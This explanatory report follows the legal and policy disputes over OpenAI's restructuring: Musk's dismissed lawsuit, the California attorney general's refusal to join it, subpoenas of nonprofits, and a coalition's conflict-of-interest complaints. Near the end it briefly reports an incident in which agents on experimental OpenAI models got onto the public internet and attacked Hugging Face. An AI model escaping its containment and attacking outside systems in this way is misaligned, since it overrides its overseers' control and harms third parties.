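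After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours on May 18 to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* reported. Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding the same day, saying, "Claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment are dismissed as untimely" (PC Gamer, *Took too long now your case is gone*). The claim against Microsoft therefore failed, Field reported in *Jury dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman*.

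Musk had filed the federal case on August 5, 2024. Under the statute of limitations, he had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, counted from when he discovered the wrong or should have discovered it. His trust claim was therefore late if he had good reason to know of the breach before August 5, 2021, and his unjust enrichment claim was late if he had good reason to know before August 5, 2022.

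The January order records several events before both dates:

- **2017:** Musk began to suspect that his co-founders were swindling him, by his own testimony, and stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million.
- **August 2018:** Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit company.
- **March 2019:** Altman sent him a draft of the announcement. Five days later Musk asked him to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company.
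- **July 2019:** Microsoft announced that it was investing $1 billion.
- **September 2020:** Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He made his last payment to the nonprofit the same month.

Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and hidden how much it had changed. He said he understood this only in 2023, when Microsoft announced a further $10 billion investment. Altman had told him in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit", though the cap on investors' profits was above $250 billion. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap or informed him that nearly all the nonprofit's assets had moved to the company.

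That reasonably explains why Musk did not know everything. But the deadline also depended on what he should have found out, and the 2020 post weakens his case there. A major donor who believed that Microsoft had captured his charity had good reason to ask where its property had gone.

### Musk's appeal and the second phase

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, according to the Washington Examiner. The appeal would be difficult because appeals judges seldom overturn a finding about what a person knew and when. If he won, the court would probably order another trial rather than decide for itself whether a trust existed.

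The second phase could also delay an appeal. After the verdict, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* that both sides were turning to a possible trial of Musk's antitrust claims. That phase also includes OpenAI's counterclaims. Federal appeals usually have to wait for a final judgment on the whole case, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on the claims already resolved.

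### What nobody decided

The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder, which saw the verdict form. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had breached one. The judge dismissed the claims without deciding those questions either, so she had no reason to put a value on the assets.

A verdict for Musk that a trust existed would have covered only part of the coalition's case, because he relied on the terms of his own gifts, about $38 million. The coalition relied on the certificate of incorporation, which covers all of the nonprofit's property, whoever donated it. The nonprofit would have owed the wider duty under the certificate even if a jury found that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts.

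### The attorney general's deadline

The finding that Musk sued too late does not bind the attorney general, because it concerns what Musk knew. The attorney general also has much longer to act, since California Government Code section 12596 allows him ten years from the time a claim arises to enforce a charitable trust or recover a charity's property. That period would end in 2029 at the earliest for the assets that left the nonprofit after March 2019, and in October 2035 for the October 2025 recapitalization.

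He also would not face the arguments over standing that took up much of Musk's case. He could cite Gonzalez Rogers's view that California law applies to OpenAI's assets, although a state judge would not have to follow it.

Bonta's own agreement with OpenAI, the MOU, is a bigger obstacle. He reserved his rights in it, but OpenAI would say that it and its investors had relied on his decision not to object. A claim over the 2019 transfers, or evidence that OpenAI had given him inaccurate information, would be easier to reconcile with the MOU than a direct challenge to the deal. Delay would also make the deal harder to undo. In April 2026, less than six months after closing, OpenAI was already arguing that reversing the deal would upset the plans of everyone who had since relied on it.

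## How did the coalition use Musk's case while keeping apart from him?

In April 2025 Musk was asking Bonta for the state's backing in his lawsuit against OpenAI, and the coalition was asking Bonta to file a separate suit. The coalition's leaders described their request as the more limited one. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*, Fred Blackwell told Politico that they were not trying to block OpenAI's change of status. He said he only wanted assets built up for the public good to keep serving that purpose.

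Outsiders could easily miss the difference between the coalition's position and Musk's. The petitioners had asked Bonta to freeze the restructuring until he had a valuation, but Bloomberg reported in its headline that they were urging him to block the conversion. They had also used Musk's bid as their minimum price and argued, as he did, that OpenAI held its property in a charitable trust.

The watchdog group Public Citizen had already used Musk's claims without siding with him. Soon after his first lawsuit in 2024, it sent Bonta a letter highlighting Musk's claims that OpenAI had stopped publishing details of its models for commercial reasons. Its president, Robert Weissman, said in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* that the suit "shines a light" on OpenAI's conduct. But he suggested a remedy Musk had not asked for, a payment to a charitable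 foundation.

### Bonta's refusal to join Musk

Musk and Zilis applied to be relators, private people who sue in the state's name with the attorney general's permission. That status would have let them pursue the nonprofit's property on the public's behalf. Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, turned them down on April 14, five days after the coalition filed its petition.

Noble wrote that Musk apparently "seeks the charitable assets for his own use", according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). She added that a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome. She also found that Musk had not shown how his action would benefit the public, as Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025).

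Musk's lawyer replied the next day that Noble had misunderstood the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if it kept its nonprofit structure. He also said that former OpenAI employees and the coalition of labor and charitable groups had joined Musk in urging a stop to the transition. That made the coalition sound like Musk's ally. It shared some of his objections, but its leaders were then telling reporters that stopping the conversion was not their goal.

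OpenAI told the judge about the refusal within a day, in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk asked the attorney general's office to reconsider, and in June Noble wrote that she had no statutory basis for doing so and was answering only "as a courtesy" (MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025)).

Most of Noble's reported reasons were about Musk, so they did not count against the coalition's petition. If anything, they favored an applicant that did not plan to own the assets. But the coalition had cited Musk's bid to show what the charity's property was worth, while the office it was petitioning treated his interest in that property as a reason to keep away from him.

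### OpenAI's answer to the petition

OpenAI's lawyers, Ann O'Leary and William Savitt, answered the coalition on May 15 in a 13-page letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They wrote that the petition's main legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall", and accused powerful detractors, Musk above all, of having "sponsored a false narrative" about the company. The newsletter Obsolete, which obtained the letter, reported in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025) that the letter used Musk's name nearly twenty times.

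The letter did contain a defense on the merits, and parts of it were strong:

- The nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its equity in the for-profit company, and it still held them.
- The nonprofit had transferred property to that company in 2019, but received a capped stake of equal value in return. An independent valuation, commissioned by its board, had set the price.
- The health care conversions of the 1990s were a poor precedent, because the state had relied on a statute about health facilities.
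- Since the nonprofit would keep control, a valuation that assumed a sale of control made no sense, and Musk's "sham bid" was irrelevant.

The lawyers faulted the petitioners for claiming that OpenAI meant to end nonprofit control, but, as Obsolete pointed out, that was OpenAI's announced plan when the coalition filed its petition in April. OpenAI dropped the plan only on May 5. The lawyers also cited Noble's refusal of Musk in reply to the petition's claim that the nonprofit was violating its exempt status. Noble had written that questions about OpenAI's tax exemption were for the Internal Revenue Service.

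A legal argument is not wrong just because a competitor agrees with it, and the letter offered no evidence that Musk or anyone else had prompted the petition. Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity was indignant. He told Obsolete that OpenAI's representatives had been emailing coalition members to propose a partnership "built on trust, transparency, and shared goals" and were "now implying that we are working with Musk".

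### The subpoenas

OpenAI then sought such evidence. By October 2025, at least seven nonprofits had disclosed that OpenAI had served them with subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) in Musk's case. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists the San Francisco Foundation, the coalition's co-leader, among them. Encode, which had worked with the coalition on its August open letter, also received one. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed more than one coalition member but named only the foundation.

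Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, said a few of the questions concerned its relations with Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Meta. The rest were requests for everything it had about OpenAI's structure and governance. She called these requests "clearly a fishing expedition" into the coalition's strategy. Bell said the foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier and told them it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. Neither Field nor the Chronicle reported any evidence of such a relationship.

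OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company subpoenaed Encode because it had filed a brief opposing the restructuring in Musk's case, and the other groups because they also seemed to oppose it and might have had Musk's backing. O'Leary said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. OpenAI could fairly ask who was paying for a campaign against it while a rival was suing it, but a request limited to Musk's and Meta's money would have answered that without the foundation's papers on how it meant to lobby the attorney general. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that even the funding question seemed hard to connect to the lawsuit.

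In August, the judge who had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's attempts to acquire the company said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying "to drive through this opening". Koenig (2025) reported on August 29, in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, that a magistrate judge had temporarily blocked further inquiries into the bid and Meta's part in it. No ruling on the San Francisco Foundation's own subpoena seems to have followed.

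By the next spring OpenAI was directing its complaints at Musk himself. On April 6, 2026, Kwon asked Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, and accused him of trying to seize the nonprofit "for his personal gain" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026)). Kwon also accused Musk and Zuckerberg of colluding while Musk sought damaging information about Altman, according to a Sacramento Bee story carried by ArcaMax. Musk's lawyer, Toberoff, had earlier attacked the attorneys general for their October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, saying that they could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025)).

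### The letter of May 6, 2026

The coalition wanted the same agreement reopened, and the trial gave it material to support its case. On May 6, while witnesses were still testifying, it asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI's planned initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It also asked him to examine whether the nonprofit's governance, and its compliance with the MOU, protected those assets from conflicts of interest.

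Aguilar said the evidence increasingly suggested that OpenAI had "withheld important facts" from Bonta, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). This accusation mattered most legally because Bonta had reserved his rights in the MOU, so a material omission would give him a reason to reopen the deal without admitting that he had struck a bad one. But in its press release, the coalition did not identify any such fact.

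It drew three broader conclusions from the trial, and each went some way beyond the exhibits.

The coalition said OpenAI's leaders had judged the company's structure by what they personally stood to gain. Brockman's private notes from 2017 do show that he doubted the nonprofit commitment while Musk was hearing reassurances. But he wrote them eight years before the MOU, so they are poor evidence of whether its safeguards work.

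The coalition said the record showed "a lack of accounting" and that charitable assets might have gone to enrich investors. The documents show that nearly all the nonprofit's intellectual property moved to the for-profit company after 2019, but not that it was transferred for less than it was worth. OpenAI's answer is an independent valuation that its lawyers described in 2025. Bonta could test that answer by obtaining the valuation and checking its assumptions.

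The coalition said text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, raised questions about whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. Its press release quoted none of the messages. Messages about possible directors would show that Microsoft had a say in the board's membership, but not that it chose the directors. OpenAI had told Bonta in 2025 that Microsoft had never controlled it, had no seat on the nonprofit's board, and had given up its nonvoting observer seat in July 2024 after less than a year.

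OpenAI's lawyers used Bonta's oversight in their defense. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Sarah Eddy told the jury in her closing argument that the nonprofit had roughly $200 billion in assets and that two state attorneys general were supervising how it used them. That figure already exceeds the coalition's published minimum of $180 billion, so a new valuation would have to show that the nonprofit should have received a larger share of the company, not just that its holding is worth a great deal.

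### The Cerebras contract

About a week after the jury found against Musk, the coalition sent Bonta another letter, this time about OpenAI's agreement to buy computing equipment and infrastructure from the chipmaker Cerebras Systems. Cerebras's website listed Altman, Brockman, OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo and co-founder Ilya Sutskever as investors, Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* (2026). Cerebras had also disclosed the ties in a filing for its public offering. The coalition called them "evidence of self-dealing". It asked Bonta to investigate the contract, find out whether OpenAI had withheld details from him, and compel OpenAI to produce documents. It also asked him to "reaffirm oversight of OpenAI's structure", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Bosses Face Sacramento Heat Over Cerebras Chip Ties* (2026).

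The coalition cited section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which covers transactions between a charity and a business in which one of its directors has a material financial interest. Such a deal can be lawful if, for example, directors without a stake approve it after learning the facts and reasonably concluding that it is fair and that the charity could not get better terms elsewhere. Because of the shareholdings, OpenAI might have needed to follow that procedure, but they don't show whether it did. The disclosures that Russell described also don't show that Altman or D'Angelo voted on the contract, or that OpenAI overpaid.

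It is also unclear who the buyer was. If it was the for-profit company, as seems likely, the coalition would have to persuade a court that section 5233 covers purchases by a charity's subsidiary. Sutskever is a weak example in any case, because he had left OpenAI in 2024. Russell's article includes no reply from OpenAI. The nearest thing to a reply is in OpenAI's May 2025 letter, where its lawyers told Bonta that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy after the crisis of November 2023.

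### The Report Card

In October 2026, a year after the recapitalization, the coalition published an *OpenAI Report Card* (2026). On nonprofit control, it concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". That July, OpenAI had added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to the boards of both the nonprofit and the PBC. On September 9, it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board only, about six weeks before the MOU's deadline for adding such a director. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors then also sat on the PBC's board, compared with all but one at closing. That is a slightly smaller share, and it complies with the agreement. The coalition is therefore objecting to the terms Bonta accepted at least as much as to OpenAI.

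The coalition also said that discovery in Musk's case, the exchange of evidence before trial, had "revealed a pattern of self-dealing", and gave three main examples.

| Company | OpenAI insider's interest | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own equity | $20 billion contract, signed about two months after the MOU |
| Helion Energy | Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion | Talks about buying power |
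| Sierra | Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, is its chief executive | An OpenAI "Frontier Partner" |

A court filing in Musk's case showed that Altman's personal stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI totaled more than $2 billion. The case was less important as a source on Cerebras, because the coalition's own May letter cited Cerebras's public disclosures for those holdings.

These are serious conflicts for people who run a charity's main asset, particularly when most of the directors who should police them serve on both boards. But the list doesn't establish "self-dealing". OpenAI was only negotiating with Helion, and a partnership with Taylor's company might be on ordinary terms. To prove the charge, an investigator would need board minutes, recusal records and prices from competing suppliers.

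Not For Private Gain (2026), a separate group that says it has taken no money from OpenAI's competitors, reached a related but more cautious view in September. It saw early warning signs that the nonprofit was not overseeing the PBC as intended under the agreements and might lack the staff and access to do so. It added that much of the relevant information was not public.

### Bonta's lawsuit

Bonta is not known to have ordered the valuation or reopened the MOU. He did sue OpenAI on November 15, 2026, but over a July incident in which agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's office accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

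The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, so the official who protects charities is suing a charity. Bonta brought the case under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance (a danger or harm to the community at large), not under the charity statute. If he wins, a court could order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and impose penalties, but it would not set a price on the nonprofit's assets or move them to an independent body. Any penalty the nonprofit had to pay would reduce those assets.

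Bonta's suit overlaps with the coalition's complaints in one respect. It alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, an outcome the coalition says the overlapping boards make likely. But the suit treats the nonprofit and the business together as "OpenAI", and its opening allegations concern failures in testing and monitoring, not which board should have prevented them. OpenAI had responded to the Hugging Face attack by urging Governor Gavin Newsom to strengthen California's AI safety law, with shutdown controls and independent audits. The coalition objected in the Report Card that the company's own reforms remained voluntary.

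Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. Musk's lawyers, by contrast, had obtained private notes and text messages. This helps explain why the coalition found Musk's case so useful. The coalition had no power to demand documents and had been asking Bonta to use his.

### Was the association worth it?

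Musk's case brought OpenAI's conflicts to a wider audience. On May 12, during the trial, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine colleagues asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share offerings, to vet OpenAI's filings carefully. They cited Altman's investments and the risk to state pension funds, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). But they were concerned about investors, and the commission, which protects future shareholders, has no duty to get the nonprofit a better deal.

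Using Musk's case exposed the coalition to suspicion and distracted from its campaign. Nonprofit leaders told the Chronicle that the subpoenas could damage their credibility by hinting at ties to Musk, whatever their answers were. Bell complained to Field that "a story about the subpoenas" was displacing the one about who would control public assets. Small groups outside the coalition suffered more tangible harm. The Midas Project, a one-person watchdog, could not buy legal insurance after receiving its subpoena.

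The suspicion that the coalition was a front for Musk probably did little harm in Bonta's office, where it mattered most. Bonta's deputy rejected Musk for having a personal stake, whereas the coalition was asking for the assets to go to independent charities. Its members do have a milder interest, since some of them could receive grants from whoever holds the money. One member, the faith-based organizing network PICO California, has already accepted $450,000 from OpenAI's nonprofit and told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it would stay in the coalition, which would be odd if the coalition were a front for Musk.

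The documents helped the coalition more than its association with Musk hurt it, but they only raised questions for Bonta to investigate and didn't prove that OpenAI had shortchanged the charity. Some of the answers may emerge without Musk or Bonta. Cerebras had to disclose its investors' ties to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI would have to report significant dealings with its directors and executives if it did the same.
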